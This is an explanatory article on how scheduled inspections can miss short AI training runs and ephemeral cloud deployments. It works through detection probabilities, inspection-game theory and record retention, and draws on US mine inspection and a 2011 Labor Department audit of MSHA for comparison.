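# Auditing short-lived AI training runs and cloud deployments under scheduled inspection

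## Why a visit to a fixed site can miss an AI training run

A scheduled inspection is a visit or audit that is due at a set frequency, such as once a year. Governments have long inspected mines, factories and power stations this way, and some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) would set a similar schedule for auditing the companies that build large models. The method suits things that outlast the inspection interval, which is the time between two successive inspections of the same site or company. An AI company's buildings usually last that long, but the work inside them often doesn't. Between visits, a company can train a model from start to finish, or rent computers, run a model on them and return them. A regulator who relies on visits alone may never see such short-lived work, however large it is.

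### What training and deployment leave behind

A large AI model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. A training run is one continuous computation that sets or changes these weights. Software feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring such runs, describes them as making thousands or millions of updates on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. The largest models cannot be trained on a single chip because the weights and the other values that training must store exceed the memory of any one device, as the tutorial *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains.

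Hardware at this scale breaks down, so developers save checkpoints (copies of the weights at one moment of training) and restart from the latest one after a crash. When the run ends, the final weights, data, code and logs remain, along with any checkpoints the developer chose to keep. The chips hold no lasting trace of the run because the next job overwrites their memory.

Pretraining is the long first training run, over trillions of fragments of text. Fine-tuning adjusts existing weights on a smaller set of chosen examples. It can leave only a small file behind, because some methods freeze the original weights and train only an add-on called an adapter. In *MoE$^2$-LoRA* (2026), the adapter for a model with 30 billion weights contains 39 million numbers, about 0.13% of the total.

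In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and a training update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts and scores survive only if somebody stores them. The model spends much of such a run writing its attempts. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), writing took up 87% of a typical step for the larger of the two models in the main reinforcement stage. An inspector on site would therefore mostly see the chips doing the same work they do when a finished model serves customers.

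Running a model for customers is called deployment. Many developers deploy in the cloud, on computers they rent from a provider for as long as they need them. They often rent a virtual machine, a slice of a physical computer that the provider's software creates and deletes on request. An ephemeral deployment is a model running on cloud machines that somebody creates for one task and then deletes. It produces no new weights. Once the machines are deleted, the chips go to another customer, and the remaining traces are the model's outputs, anything the customer copied elsewhere, and the provider's records of the rental.

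### What an inspector can examine

An inspector can examine a site, a company, a model or an activity, and access to one does not give access to the others. At a site, such as a data centre, the inspector can count chips, read electricity meters and check locks. At a company, the inspector can review accounts, contracts and written procedures, and question staff. A model is a file that anyone with a copy can test at any time, but the tests show how it behaves now and give only limited evidence of how it came to behave that way. An inspector can observe an activity, meaning the training run or deployment itself, only while it is happening.

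Developers often train AI models on chips at other companies' sites. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the developer trained its largest model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips in clusters managed by another firm, Prime Intellect. The 4-billion-weight model in *SHARE* (2026) was trained in a third party's cloud. An inspector visiting either developer's premises might not have found any of those chips, and one visiting the data centre a month after the run could have found them in use by another customer.

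An inspector can learn more about past activity from visiting a mine or factory than from visiting a data centre. Tunnels, ventilation and machinery mostly stay in place for months, so a visit in June yields evidence about the months since January. A data centre's building and chips also stay in place, but the chips look the same whatever ran on them. Shavit stresses that large training runs have a big physical and logistical footprint. But he argues that even at a known facility, an observer can't easily tell training a model for social benefit from training one for crime, because the hardware is identical and only the code and data differ.

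### How long a run lasts

Four quantities determine the length of a run: the total number of operations $C$, the number of chips $N$, the peak speed of each chip $p$, and the share $u$ of that peak that training achieves.

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times p \times u}$$

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, performs $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second. At that rate, a run of $10^{25}$ operations takes 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days, and a run of $10^{26}$ takes about 29 days. AI laws use both amounts as compute thresholds, above which a rule applies. The smallest cluster that can fit a run between two annual visits has about 800 such chips for $10^{25}$ operations and 8,000 for $10^{26}$.

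These assumptions are somewhat generous. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an openly documented 70-billion-weight model trained in Switzerland, puts the computation at $6.74 \times 10^{24}$ operations and the main run at around 6 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Each chip therefore averaged about $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, compared with the $4 \times 10^{14}$ assumed above. At that rate, 100,000 chips would finish the Apertus run in two and a half days if spreading the work over so many chips caused no loss of efficiency, though it probably would.

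Most published runs used far slower clusters than the one in the example. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining a 560-billion-weight model on more than 20 trillion text fragments within 30 days. That took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per fragment. The cluster therefore ran at roughly a thirtieth of the example's speed.

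Faster clusters do not necessarily shorten training runs, because developers can use the extra speed to train bigger models. They have tended to do so. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the computing used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.

The table compares these runs with others from 2025 and 2026. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent, *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) presents a method for making models reason more briefly, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reasoning model that brought the Chinese company DeepSeek wide attention. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

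| Source | What the run did | Chips | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MoE$^2$-LoRA* | Fine-tuning, three models of up to 30 billion weights | 8 | 35 minutes to 3 hours |
| *Glasseek* | Fine-tuning, 9 billion weights | 16 | about 15 hours |
| *Glasseek* | Reinforcement learning, same model | 32 | about 48 hours |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Reinforcement learning, 30 billion weights | 16 | 76 hours |
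| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reinforcement learning, R1 | 512 | about 80 hours |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reinforcement learning, R1-Zero | 512 | about 198 hours |
| *Anti-Length Shift* | Reinforcement learning, 1.5 to 32 billion weights | 16 to 64 | 7 to 10 days |
| *SHARE* | Pretraining, 4 billion weights | 8 | 656 hours (27 days) |
| *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* | Pretraining, 560 billion weights | tens of thousands | within 30 days |
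| Ettinger and colleagues | All stages, 32 billion weights | up to 1,024 | about 56 days |
| *Apertus* | Pretraining, 70 billion weights | 4,096 | about 90 days (an estimate for a settled system) |

Every entry is several times shorter than a year, and all but the last are well under a quarter. DeepSeek's text says the stage that produced its widely used R1 model took "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours". Four days is 96 hours, but 80 is the better figure because 512 chips running for 80 hours makes about 41,000 chip-hours, the number in the company's cost table. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the cost of training R1 as $294,000, a figure DeepSeek first disclosed in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, on top of some $6 million of earlier spending. An inspector could therefore have examined the underlying model thoroughly, left, and missed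 the stage that turned it into a reasoning model.

The Olmo 3 record shows how a single project is divided into stages. Pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, so a visitor in the third week would have seen only pretraining. Two parallel runs on more specialised data followed, which took about a day and a half, including merging and testing the results. Training on long documents then took about a day. The team spent the remaining nine days or so on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, running each stage several times with different settings.

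This sample leans heavily towards academic groups and companies that release their weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not publish how long their flagship runs last, and those are the runs a regulator would most want to time. A published cost is not enough to work out a run's length. Ettinger and colleagues note that reports often give one dollar figure, such as $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 2.8 million chip-hours, which could mean 57 days on 2,048 chips or 12 days on 10,000. Chip-hours are also not enough without the number of chips. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 chip-hours for its reinforcement-learning run, which would take four days on 8 chips or half a day on 64.

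### Three ways to miss a run

An inspector who visits once a year may never learn of a training run that a developer completed between visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this problem as separate from checking what developers declare. To rule out undeclared computing, a verifier has to account for the use of every known data centre and also establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to get round checks that depend on where chips are.

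A run can also be missed because it is too small. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to the use of thousands of chips for multiple months, to avoid intruding on smaller work. R1's reinforcement learning stage used 512 chips for 80 hours, which is below both thresholds.

An inspector may also learn of a run too late to stop it. A developer might report in December, fully and truthfully, a run that ended in April. If the rule required a safety test before training passed some point, it is too late for that test, and the weights already exist. Shavit points out that people can copy weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. A fine is still possible, and the prospect of one may deter the next developer, but fines can't recover the copies. Similarly, an inspector who learns of an ephemeral deployment after the machine is gone can't undo what the model did to the outside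 world.

Finally, an inspector may know that a run happened but be unable to establish what it consisted of. Researchers can have this problem with their own work. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, used a server with eight chips, but the pretraining run it could document used three and was recovered from two logged segments totalling 19 hours and 13 minutes. The paper reports 57.65 chip-hours as the auditable compute for pretraining and makes no claim about the full budget. It also does not present the compute for a later fine-tuning attempt as the compute for its best model. An outsider examining a developer with something to hide starts from a worse position than these researchers, who had every reason to find the answer.

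Honest records can also be incomplete. The table of chip-hours in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* covers the released model and its direct ancestors but omits tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. Such omissions can be large. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports 2,472 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, of which failed attempts used 775, nearly a third. By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues released their intermediate checkpoints, training data, code and logs, which gives an outsider far more to check. The evidence can therefore survive if the developer keeps it, though few companies that treat their weights as trade secrets would hand over so much.

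Each reason a visit can miss a run has a fairly close remedy. If inspectors might not know about a run, regulators can require advance notice, a declaration made to them before an activity starts. In the version that the UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines, the chip supplier confirms the notice before granting access to the chips. If inspectors might arrive too late, a hold point can stop the work at a set stage until somebody has made a check or a waiting period has ended. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to the developer's systems and staff, can also help. If a run has already ended, inspectors can use retrospective verification, which checks the developer's account against records. This requires a retention period long enough for the records to survive, and commitments, short digital fingerprints lodged at a known time, to expose later alterations.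 Shavit proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights, which inspectors could match to the developer's transcript of the training. Meters and network recorders can stay at the site between visits, and whistleblowers and staff interviews may reveal what instruments do not record. Baker and colleagues think that the methods relying on people could begin with little preparation, while those built into or around the chips will probably remain open to circumvention until research on them advances considerably.

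## The chance that an inspection finds a short activity

Suppose an inspector visits a developer on $n$ days of the year and picks each day at random, independently of the others. A training run lasts $d$ days. One visit falls within the run with probability $d/365$ and misses it with probability $1 - d/365$. All $n$ visits miss with probability $(1 - d/365)^n$, so the chance that at least one falls within the run is

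$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{365}\right)^n$$

With four visits a year, the inspector has about an 8.5% chance of arriving during an 8-day run and a 47% chance of arriving during a 54-day run. For the 80 hours of reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1, the chance is 3.6%. Raising the chance to 90% for the 8-day run would take about 104 visits a year, or two a week.

An inspector on site may also fail to notice the run. If the chance of noticing it is $q$, then $q \times d/365$ replaces $d/365$ in the formula. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a formula of the same shape to data-protection audits. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those 8. The auditor therefore has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits. The book concludes that the frequency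 of audits matters less than the detection rate within each. That is reasonable for a fault that lasts until the next audit. An 8-day run is over by then, so with four visits a year, even an inspector who never overlooks anything will miss it more than nine times in ten.

### Evidence that outlasts the run

A visit can also succeed after the run has ended if usable evidence remains. If the evidence survives for $r$ days, the inspector has a detection window of $d + r$ days to arrive in:

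$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{d + r}{365}\right)^n$$

With 180 days of surviving evidence, the window for an 8-day run is 188 days, and four random visits find the run with a probability of about 94%. A single visit would find it slightly more than half the time. For a 90% chance with four visits, about 152 days of evidence are enough, so five months of records do the work of a hundred extra visits. (If the inspector draws four new dates each January and the window straddles the new year, the 94% falls to 91% at worst.)

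Evenly spaced visits are more likely than random ones to catch a run when the developer ignores the dates, because random dates sometimes bunch together. Quarterly visits are about 91 days apart, so one of them falls within a 54-day run 59% of the time, compared with 47% for random visits. Once $d + r$ is at least as long as the interval between visits, a visit always takes place during the run or before its evidence expires. For an 8-day run, the evidence must survive for 84 days with quarterly visits and 357 days with annual ones.

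This guarantee assumes that the evidence is complete and truthful. A developer who deletes the logs of one run cuts $r$ to zero for that run, and one who edits them may leave the inspector with a convincing record of a different activity. There can also be too little evidence to reach a conclusion. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports a performance measure to an auditor over 12 rounds. When the company based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, the auditor had to allow for a chance error of about 10 percentage points instead of 3. The company could then overstate its results by 5 points without being detected, even if the auditor checked every round. A rule that flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases caught the company at the first audit, but it would also flag a company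 that had only a few cases to report.

### When the developer chooses the date

The analysis so far assumes that the run's starting date is independent of the inspection dates. A developer with something to hide would time the run to avoid inspections. If inspections follow a published quarterly schedule, the developer can start the morning after one and have three months before the next. Any run whose detection window is shorter than the interval between inspections can then escape detection every time.

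Burnat and Davidson also tested this with a simulated company that knew which four of the 12 rounds the auditor would check. It reported honestly in those and overstated its results in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it in 30 simulations. When the auditor drew the rounds at random and kept them private, it caught the company in all 30, even when the company guessed which rounds would be checked and reported honestly in those. But this company misreported many times, which gave the auditor many chances to catch it. If it had misreported in only one round, four secret audits out of 12 would have caught it a third of the time. The data are also synthetic, and the simulation contains no costs or rewards, so it can't show how often real companies would try this.

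Some field evidence shows that organisations adjust their behaviour to the timing of inspections. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, studied US nursing homes, where inspections are typically unannounced but follow a fairly predictable schedule. The homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached, and patient survival followed the same pattern.

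Keeping the dates secret is therefore not enough if the developer can work out when a visit is unlikely. If the number of visits is fixed at four a year, for example, a developer who has received all four by October knows that no more will come that year. Four independent random dates all fall before the last eight days of December about 91.5% of the time, so a developer willing to wait can usually find a safe slot for an 8-day run.

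Inspectors can avoid this by making the schedule "memoryless", so that the chance of a visit tomorrow is the same regardless of past visits. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a scheduling method that rejects any plan whose gaps between inspections differ too much from the exponential distribution, which has this property. The drawback is that the number of visits varies from year to year and some gaps are long. At an average of four visits a year, about one gap in eight would exceed 188 days.

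Inspectors may also warn the developer that they are coming. With a week's warning, the developer can save a checkpoint, pause the run and resume it after the inspectors leave. The table compares the three arrangements for an 8-day run when the developer picks the starting date.

| Four visits a year | No evidence survives | Evidence survives 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, published dates | 0% | 100% |
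| Secret, memoryless dates (four on average) | 8.4% | 87% |
| Secret dates, but a week's warning | about 0% | 87%, if the developer can't alter the evidence |

Secret inspection dates are better when the inspector must catch the run in progress, but dates can be published when the records last, and publishing them is then the better choice. The choice also depends on what the inspections are meant to encourage. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle model a long project on which the worker may shirk. They find that predictable inspections are best if the work mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns. Safety precautions during a training run seem closer to preventing breakdowns, though the model covers continuing effort rather than a single hidden run.

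### Inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited visits faces someone who may break a rule and wants to avoid detection. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the research organisation RAND, presents an early example. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a fixed period or series of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. In von Stengel's description of the game (*Recursive Inspection Games*, 2014), the inspected party can count the visits and violates at most once, and the inspector catches the violation only by visiting in the same period.

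In this example, the inspector has one visit to use over two periods. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none, and the developer's score is the negative of the inspector's. The table gives the inspector's score for each pair of choices in the first period.

| | Developer waits | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 (no visit is left, so the developer violates safely in the second period) | +1 |
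| Inspector stays away | 0 (the visit must come in the second period, so the developer complies) | −1 |

Neither side can afford to be predictable. Let $p$ be the chance that the inspector visits in the first period. A developer who violates at once gains 1 with probability $1 - p$ and loses 1 with probability $p$, which averages $1 - 2p$. A developer who waits gains 1 only if the inspector has already used the visit, which averages $p$. The inspector does best by making these two equal:

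$$1 - 2p = p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The developer's average gain is then 1/3 either way. By the same reasoning, the developer should violate in the first period with probability 1/3. The inspector saves the visit for the second period with probability 2/3, because after a first-period visit the developer knows it can violate in the second without being inspected.

Von Stengel also solves the game for $n$ periods and $m$ visits. With the scores above, the chance of a visit in the first period should be

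$$p = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \binom{n-1}{i}}{\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i}}$$

where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ periods out of $n$. A year holds about 45 periods of eight days. With four visits, the formula gives 8.7%, almost the same as the 8.5% for random visits. The best strategy stops the developer from exploiting the count of visits, but it can't make four visits reach much further than they did before.

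Later versions relax some of Dresher's assumptions. Von Stengel allows several violations with different rewards, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material, which are worth the most once the thief has enough for a bomb. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best probability of inspecting doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This is useful because an inspector usually doesn't know about undetected violations.

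Another change lets the inspector announce the odds of a visit while keeping the dates secret. The inspector might use a roulette wheel that both sides can check. In von Stengel's version, a caught violation is a loss for both sides because the inspection scheme has failed to deter it. The inspector commits to the same odds as before, and the developer now complies for as long as any visits remain. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership and argue that it naturally suits inspections. The reason, according to Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) in *Inspection Games over Time*, is that an inspector can credibly announce a strategy and stick to it, but someone who intends to break the rules cannot.

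The weakness is that the developer violates freely after the last visit. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspection, with a public randomising device. The developer would then never know that the last visit had passed.

### Sampling among many runs

A developer may carry out hundreds of runs in a year, and the inspector may have time to check only some of their records. Let $N$ be the number of runs on the list, $k$ the number that break a rule and $n$ the number that the inspector draws at random. The chance of drawing at least one violating run is

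$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only lawful runs. If 5 runs out of 200 break a rule and the inspector draws 20, the chance of finding at least one of the 5 is 41%. The inspector would need to draw 74 for a 90% chance. If only one run breaks a rule, the chance of finding it is $n/N$, so a sample of 20 finds it 10% of the time and a 90% chance takes 180 draws. Sampling is therefore better at finding repeated violations than a single one, which is a weakness if one forbidden run is enough to produce a dangerous model.

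These figures assume that a check always recognises a violating run and that the list is complete. If the developer leaves a run off the list, inspectors cannot select it, however large the sample. Inspectors can also sample chips, as Shavit proposes, or random segments of a declared run. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running those segments to see whether the results roughly match.

A developer could also divide a forbidden run into smaller ones, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies as a major risk. Splitting makes the sample more likely to include some part of the work, because $k$ goes up, but each part may look lawful alone if the rule has a compute threshold. The proposed remedy is to make each run start from random weights that a verifier can reproduce from an agreed seed (a number that fixes the random choices), so that one run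 could not secretly continue another. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so it would need a different check, such as adding up the computation used to train a model and all its ancestors.

The inspector can give some runs a higher chance of inspection than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends concentrating on the places where faults are most likely. For AI, that might mean checking every run above some size and a sample of the rest. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reports a similar result from arms control, that inspectors should put more effort where a violator would gain more. But small runs must still have some chance of inspection, or a developer who knows the rule will use small runs to avoid it.

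### Deterring a run and preventing one

Finding a violation late can still discourage the next one. Let $g$ be what a developer gains from an undetected violation and $s$ the net loss if an inspector detects it. Avenhaus shows that compliance is the better choice when the average loss exceeds the average gain:

$$P \times s > (1 - P) \times g$$

Four random visits have an 8.5% chance of finding an 8-day run, so the loss from being caught has to be nearly 11 times the gain to deter it. If evidence of the run lasts 180 days, the chance rises to 94%, and a loss of about 6% of the gain is enough.

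Those are net losses, and a developer who has already sold or used the model may keep the gain after detection. The fine then has to exceed $g/P$, which is about 12 times the gain when the chance of detection is 8.5% and slightly more than the gain when it is 94%. Avenhaus finds the same relation for ticket checks on public transport, where the passenger loses nothing by paying once the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. Whether or not the developer keeps the gain, lasting evidence lowers the necessary penalty to one a court might impose.

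Earlier detection further lowers the penalty needed to deter a violation when the violator's gain grows with time. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's models, a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, and one interim visit can find it sooner. Suppose the interim visit can fall at the end of any of the first eleven months. Even a violator who watches for it will comply if the penalty exceeds six months' gain. Without the interim visit, the penalty would have to exceed twelve months' gain. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, has long described its aim similarly, as deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

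Nuclear material is a weaker comparison for model weights. Someone diverting nuclear material may need many months to gather enough for a bomb, so an inspector who finds the first theft can prevent the rest. With weights, a single theft or release is enough, and a later fine cannot recover the copies. A penalty on the developer may not deter a thief at all.

Surviving evidence doesn't help an inspector catch a run in progress. Of the 94% chance of finding the 8-day run, only 8.5 percentage points come from visits during the run. With evenly spaced quarterly visits and enough surviving evidence, the inspector finds every run, but more than 90% of the time the run has already ended, on average about six weeks earlier. To stop a run, the inspector has to find it before it reaches the forbidden size. Shavit suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of that size and sampling chips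 on a rolling basis. With visits alone, an inspector would have to come at least every eight days, or 46 times a year, to be sure of arriving during an 8-day run. Even then, a developer who knew the dates could pause the run for each visit.

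## How mine inspection handles mines that open and close

US mine inspectors have dealt with temporary work for almost fifty years. The law sets how many times a year they must visit each mine, but many mines operate only seasonally or when there is demand for their stone or gravel, so an inspector can arrive to find nobody there.

Section 103(a) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (Mine Act) requires inspectors to examine every underground mine in its entirety at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor, carries out the inspections. It may not warn the operator (the company running the mine) of an inspection, according to *COVID-19* (2023), an audit by the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG). Inspectors who find a violation issue a citation, and the operator must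 correct the fault and may have to pay a penalty. In 2010, inspections at more than 14,000 mines led to 172,035 citations and orders and $146.4 million in fines, according to an earlier OIG audit, *MSHA Must More Consistently Determine the Number of Required Inspections* (2011).

### Notices of opening and closing

Mine operators must tell MSHA when they will be working, even though warning them of inspections is banned. The requirement for metal and nonmetal mines, meaning all mines except coal mines, is in 30 CFR 56.1000 (surface) and 57.1000 (underground). Before starting, the operator must report the approximate or actual start date, the mine's name and location, the company's name and address, the person in charge, and whether work will be continuous or intermittent. When a mine closes, the person in charge must report whether the closure is temporary or permanent. MSHA estimates that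 the online form takes 20 minutes to complete.

These notices help inspectors come on a day when the mine is working without telling the operator the date in advance. But the notices can arrive very late, because the rule requires only that operators give notice before they start. Merrifield (2012), then MSHA's administrator for metal and nonmetal mines, encouraged operators to give two weeks' notice in *New Notification Alternatives to Comply with 30 C.F.R. §§ 56/57.1000*. He also reminded operators of portable plants (machinery such as rock crushers that moves between pits) to report every move. MSHA's *Small Mine E Guide* adds seasonal start-ups and closures to the events operators should report.

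The rule for underground coal is stricter. If an operator has abandoned a mine or declared it inactive, 30 CFR 75.373 forbids mining there until the operator has notified MSHA and MSHA has completed an inspection. The inspection is a hold point, whereas the operator of a gravel pit may start digging the same day it gives notice.

### Status classes

The Mine Act makes no exception for mines that operate only part of the year or have closed. MSHA created the exceptions itself by giving each mine a status that determines how many visits it is due.

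| Status | Meaning | Visits a year in 2010 (underground / surface) | Visits a year under the later policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Works full time | 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Intermittent | Works for part of the year, depending on season or demand | 2 / 1 | 0 / 1 (the class is now for surface mines only) |
| Non-producing | Produces nothing, but employees do some work there | 2 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| New | Has an identification number, but work has not begun | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
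| Temporarily idle | All miners have left, but the operator expects to reopen | no such class | 0 / 0 |
| Abandoned | Closed for the foreseeable future | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The 2010 figures cover metal and nonmetal mines, and the later ones cover all mines. A seventh class, which also gets no visits, covers abandoned coal mines whose openings the operator has sealed.

Intermittent status therefore halved the number of visits. That makes some sense, since miners there face the hazards on fewer days. But with fewer visits, each wasted trip mattered more. A surface mine due one visit went uninspected that year if the inspector came on an idle day and didn't return.

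MSHA's policy manual also sets a minimum duration. An underground mine needs an inspection in a quarter only if it spends at least 45 days of that quarter in one of the inspected classes. For a surface mine, the minimum is 90 days of a half-year. An underground mine could in principle operate for the last 44 days of one quarter and the first 44 of the next, 88 days in a row, without needing an inspection.

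### The 2011 audit

MSHA reported missing some required inspections of metal and nonmetal mines in every year from 1977 to 2007. EHS Today's *Report Cites Mine Inspection Failures* (2007) states that MSHA failed to make the required inspections at 107 of the country's 731 underground coal mines in 2006. In October 2007, the agency adopted a "100 Percent Plan", and for each of the next three fiscal years it reported completing every inspection of metal and nonmetal mines.

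Between that month and April 2011, the OIG received four complaints alleging that officials were leaving working mines out of their records or misclassifying them to reduce the number of inspections due, and recording inspections that nobody had made. The auditors tested these claims for fiscal year 2010, which ended in September 2010, by checking whether each mine had the right status and received the right number of inspections, and whether there was evidence that the recorded inspections had taken place.

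They started from a list of 16,456 metal and nonmetal mines in six districts. They sorted the districts into high, medium and low risk, drew one at random from each group, and drew 182 mines across the status classes in those three districts. For each mine, they compared the status, the reported working hours and the inspection files. They also analysed national records of "attempted inspections", in which an inspector typically arrived unannounced and found the mine empty. Under MSHA's internal rules, one attempt removed the requirement to inspect, though inspectors often came back later.

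Inspectors recorded attempted inspections at 2,226 mines that year, and 881 of these mines received no regular inspection. At 149 of the 881, the operator reported no working hours all year, so the missing inspection put no miners at risk. The other 732, where operators did report hours, made up 5.6% of the 13,081 mines that the auditors considered due for inspection, yet MSHA had reported a completion rate of 100%.

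Most of the 732 mines were small. Together they reported 1.1 million hours, an average of about 1,500 each, which is less than one full-time job. Of these mines, 202 reported 200 hours or fewer. If one person worked those hours in eight-hour days, the mine was open for at most 25 days, and a visit on a random weekday would find someone there about one time in ten. But 43 reported more than 5,000 hours, and it's harder to see why an inspector couldn't have found those at work. Among mines with an attempted inspection, 7% went without a regular one in the Southeastern district, compared with 61% in the North Central district. Winter closures may explain part of that gap, but the gap also suggests that some districts made more effort to return.

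To see how long the gaps between inspections could become, the auditors picked 71 of the 881 mines, taking the first two from each field office where there were two. As of July 2011, these mines had gone between 387 and 1,511 days since their last completed inspection, and the average was 821. The auditors chose the mines by a convenient rule rather than at random (they call this a judgmental sample), so the average may not hold for all 881. One intermittent mine with about 10 miners went 685 days between inspections. An inspector tried to visit after about 19 months, found it idle, and completed an inspection three months later.

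The auditors couldn't tell whether mines had the right status because MSHA had no clear criteria for assigning it. The Rocky Mountain district called a mine active if it reported at least 520 hours a quarter, but the Southeastern district required only that it report some hours. As a result, a mine with five to seven miners and about 12,800 hours a year was active in the Southeastern district and due two visits, while a slightly busier one in the North Central district was intermittent and due one. An inspector could change a mine's status by ticking a box, without visiting the mine or giving a reason. The auditors found no supporting document in 96 of the 108 files that contained the relevant form.

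Some new mines were also missing from the report that field offices used for tracking them. MSHA's report listed mines whose operators had requested an identification number but had not yet filed a form about the mine's ownership, which is due within 30 days of the request. MSHA's online system couldn't assign a new mine to a field office when it processed the request, and mines without a field office dropped out of the report. The auditors noticed six such mines in their sample, and when they asked, MSHA found 126. Local inspectors might not have known that these mines existed, even though the operators had applied for identification numbers.

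The auditors did not substantiate the complaint about invented inspections. The files contained notes and reports for the inspections that MSHA had recorded, although the auditors didn't assess how thorough those inspections had been. In 29 of the 32 cases where they could compare dates, MSHA had counted the inspection as complete before a supervisor reviewed it. They found no evidence that individual inspectors or supervisors had manipulated the list or the classes, and blamed the agency's policies for the false total.

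Joseph Main, then head of MSHA, accepted all five recommendations. He promised objective status criteria, better tracking of new mines, easier ways for operators to report openings and closings, and separate figures for completed and attempted inspections. He also pointed out that some intermittent mines worked fewer than 200 hours a year, which made it hard to find them open. He objected only to the statement that MSHA's inspections protect miners, writing that "MSHA cannot be in every mine, every day, on every shift" and that Congress had given operators the primary responsibility for safety.

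### Reported hours and operators' own checks

The auditors could tell that 732 mines had been working because the operators had reported it. Operators must send MSHA their employees' hours within 15 days of the end of each quarter and keep the report for five years. These reports cover the days when no inspector is present. They also come from a different process than the inspection records, so if the two contradict each other, one of them is wrong.

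The weakness of these hours reports is that operators write them. Inspectors check the hours against the mine's own records during regular inspections, so a mine that never has a regular inspection never gets this check. MSHA also estimates that about 20% of operators report late each quarter. The hours show where on the site people worked but not what they did there. A temporarily idle mine can still employ someone to make security checks, so the hours alone may not settle its status. Of 291 temporarily idle mines in the 2023 audit, 79 reported hours, and only five of those reported them solely for the office. Confirming a mine's status required a visit, but inspectors did not visit 143 of the 291 in four years.

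Operators also have to inspect their own mines. Federal rules require a competent person to examine each working place at least once a shift and record the examination. Main's remark about shifts explains why this is needed. An inspector who arrives months later can read the records, but a careless operator may not have made the examinations. Hantz (2024), in *Urgent Concerns for Miner Safety and Health*, describes visits that MSHA made in 2016 to mines in US Pacific territories where it had never carried out a mandatory inspection. An MSHA employee's summary of 14 of those visits listed workplace examinations among the programmes that were inadequate or missing. The summary covers only 13 mines and has no comparison group, so it can't show that the lack of inspections was the cause. Still, it's a reason not to rely on self-inspection that nobody checks.

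### What changed after 2011

MSHA did some of what it had promised. From February 2012, operators could report opening and closing online or through a free telephone line. The agency issued new status criteria in 2011 that relied mostly on reported hours, and staff built a spreadsheet to apply them. It revised the criteria in 2014 and 2019 to put more weight on what miners were doing at the site, but nobody updated the spreadsheet, and district staff were still using it in 2022. MSHA had also created a report to flag mines whose status looked wrong, but only 3 of 15 districts used it.

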